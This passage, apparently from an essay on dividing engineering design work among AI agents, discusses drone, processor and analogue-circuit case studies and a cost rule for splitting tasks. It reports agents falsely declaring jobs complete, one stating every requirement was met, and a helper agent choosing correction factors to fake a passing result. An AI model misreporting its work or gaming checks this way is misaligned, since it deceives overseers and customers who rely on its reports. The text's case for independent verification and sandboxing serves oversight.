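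The researchers closely examined four failed multi-program runs, two of which broke down at a handover. In one, an imported drawing lost its scale, and in the other, a table of circuit-board parameters had the wrong column name. Data contracts like the ones Jeon and colleagues used should catch a wrong column name immediately, and could catch a lost scale if every dimension had to include its unit. So some of the penalty comes from careless interfaces, which a builder can fix, rather than from having interfaces at all.

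The study also gives a strong reason to keep the checking separate. GPT-5.6 Sol had declared the job complete in 87% of its failures, and Claude Opus 5 in 74%. One agent cut a channel into the wrong face of a part. Another gave a mounting hole a role that didn't match the circuit board it came from, and stated in its final report that it had met every requirement. If the agent's own report had been the only test, a customer would have received these parts.

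### Chips designed by agents

In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe how one AI system from their company, Verkor, turned a 219-word list of requirements into a complete, factory-ready layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. The processor's benchmark score was about that of a basic Intel laptop chip from 2011. They later described this version of the system as closer to a tireless implementer than a true designer, because it needed very precise specifications and struggled with architectural decisions.

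Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reported a much larger job. The rebuilt system started from a research paper about compressing the memory that language models use. In about 80 hours, it designed a chip with 5,129 arithmetic units that performs the compression and part of the model's calculations. It chose the architecture, wrote the tests and laid the design out for a programmable chip. During testing, it found that its method for calculating exponentials was sometimes too inaccurate and replaced it with a better one.

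People still made many of the important decisions. They chose the chip, the clock speed, the number format and the language model to test with, and told the system not to handle errors. They supplied a software version to compare the results with, and changed the timing target after seeing a first design. For a separate encryption circuit, they told the system which part to redesign and that its earlier method would be too slow in a new manufacturing process. For a network switch, they wrote several pages of instructions.

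Krishna and colleagues say that human review is now the main bottleneck, and that the only remedy they have found is for designers to think through the constraints beforehand. This is close to what Drexler calls guidance. The system sometimes set goals that were too ambitious, such as for clock speed, which is another reason to leave goal-setting to people.

Both versions of the system used several agents, and Verkor didn't compare the new one with a single agent on the same job. Verkor also changed both the models and the surrounding software between versions, so the improvement can't be credited to either change alone. The evidence for the chip comes from simulation, and the full test ran a language model with only 64 tokens of context because Verkor lacked the servers for more. Real use might involve tens of thousands.

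In *CHIA*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) at Berkeley present software for building design loops in which an ordinary program controls the sequence of steps. For example, the program prompts an AI agent to write a hardware design, compiles it, runs tests on several machines and sends the results back to the agent, repeating until the design is fast enough. The researchers argue that leaving the whole process to agents makes it hard to enforce verification without a lot of human review. The agent works in an isolated container, which stops it from finding and copying the reference design it is supposed to beat.

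This is a fixed workflow that uses a capable model. Its agents improved the performance of an advanced processor, which then ran a standard set of programs totalling more than 25 trillion instructions. Cui and colleagues also let the builder choose, at each step, whether the program or the agent starts the next tool. A firm could begin with the program controlling every step and hand over individual decisions as the agent proves reliable.

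### An analogue circuit with and without a starting point

Analogue circuits are a harder test of coupling, because the exact position of each wire affects how well the circuit works. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, Yoshioka (2026) had AI agents design a circuit that converts a voltage into an 11-bit number about five million times a second. "Tapeout" is when a finished chip layout goes to the factory, and "vibe" refers to telling an AI system what is wanted without reading everything it writes.

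One design agent did each version from start to finish. The first version came with notes and a simplified layout from an older chip, the second with only the specification, and the third with the specification and a procedure to follow.

| | Older design supplied | Specification only | Specification and procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to pass all final checks | 18.9 hours | Never passed | 26.8 hours |
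| Area (thousands of square micrometres) | 36 | 100 | 55 |
| Signal quality after layout (60 dB required) | 63.7 dB | 59.9 dB | 62.0 dB |
| Extra help | None | Advice from a person, and a stronger AI agent | A stronger AI agent |

The older design made little difference to the circuit diagram, but it saved a lot of time and space in the layout. This is good evidence for Drexler's shared library. The agent working from the specification alone ran into the kind of coupling that makes a task hard to divide. When a helper agent shrank some components to fix a timing fault, the wiring around them affected the signal more, and the quality fell below the limit.

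Yoshioka set the specification, the pass criteria and the deadlines, and gave every version the same comment on layout. A supervising AI agent did the routine checking. It recalculated the results from the raw simulation data instead of accepting the design agents' figures, and it gave no design advice.

The independent checks were essential. One agent reported a signal quality of 67.0 dB because its software incorrectly modeled how nearby wires affect each other. The correct figure was 57.7 dB, a clear failure. Just before the deadline, the helper agent reported a pass at 61.8 dB after choosing correction factors that made the test result look good. The supervisor rejected this result because a real chip couldn't have used those factors without extra calibration. Every figure comes from simulations that leave out noise and small differences between components, so a manufactured chip might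 perform worse.

As with RocketAgent, one agent handled each version of the whole design while something else checked it. Yoshioka didn't try splitting the circuit among several designers, so the study can't show that one agent was better. It does show that a single agent can manage a tightly coupled design for many hours, which makes size alone a weaker reason to divide such a design.

### A rule for choosing

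A builder can decide how to arrange each part of a project by considering how strongly it depends on the other parts, how well someone can check the result, and how bad an undetected mistake would be.

Strongly coupled parts should usually go to one agent. It can have a budget, a fixed end and no memory of other projects, so giving it the whole coupled design needn't make it a goal-pursuing agent. Separate AI components can handle parts that exchange only a few known quantities. To test whether an interface is adequate, the builder can run the same job with the usual summary and again with the full record, and see whether the full record improves the result.

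It doesn't matter much whether one agent or ten produced a design if a program can check the result, for example by confirming that a parts list adds up or that a circuit follows the design rules. Where no such check exists, dividing the work gives people intermediate results to examine, which may be worth some loss of performance. An agent should never control the check on its own design.

High stakes justify a larger sacrifice. Suppose dividing a job adds C to its cost, including the cost of a slightly worse product, and lowers the chance of a serious undetected fault from p to q. If such a fault would cost L, division is worthwhile when

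(p − q) × L > C

If division adds $20,000 in cost and the potential loss is $2 million, it has to lower the chance of a fault by more than one percentage point to pay for itself. If the fault could injure someone, money is a poor measure of L, and the firm should separate the dangerous decisions anyway.

For the drone, the rule might give this arrangement:

| Job | Coupling | Checks | Stakes | Arrangement |
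|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, regulations and rival products | Weak | Look up the sources | Low | Several components in parallel |
| Propellers, motors, battery and frame | Strong | Simulation, then bench tests | Moderate before flight | One agent for one project, with separate testing software |
| Latch and camera | Weak, apart from vibration | Repeated drop tests | High | Their own component and an independent critic |
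| Tests for noise and safety | They affect every part | Mostly human judgement | High | A component that gains nothing from high scores, with an engineer's approval |
| Large orders and flights over houses | Depend on the finished design | Too late once done | High | A person decides, and the design agents have no access |

A firm can try both arrangements on its own past projects, using the same request and budget for each. With few projects, it will detect only large differences. In Kim and colleagues' tests with 20 tasks each, the margin of error was typically about 20 percentage points either way. The firm will learn more by looking at how the designs failed, especially whether a fault came from a detail lost at a handover or from an agent approving its own mistake. It should repeat the trial after each major model upgrade, because a division of work that helped the old model may hold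 back the new one.
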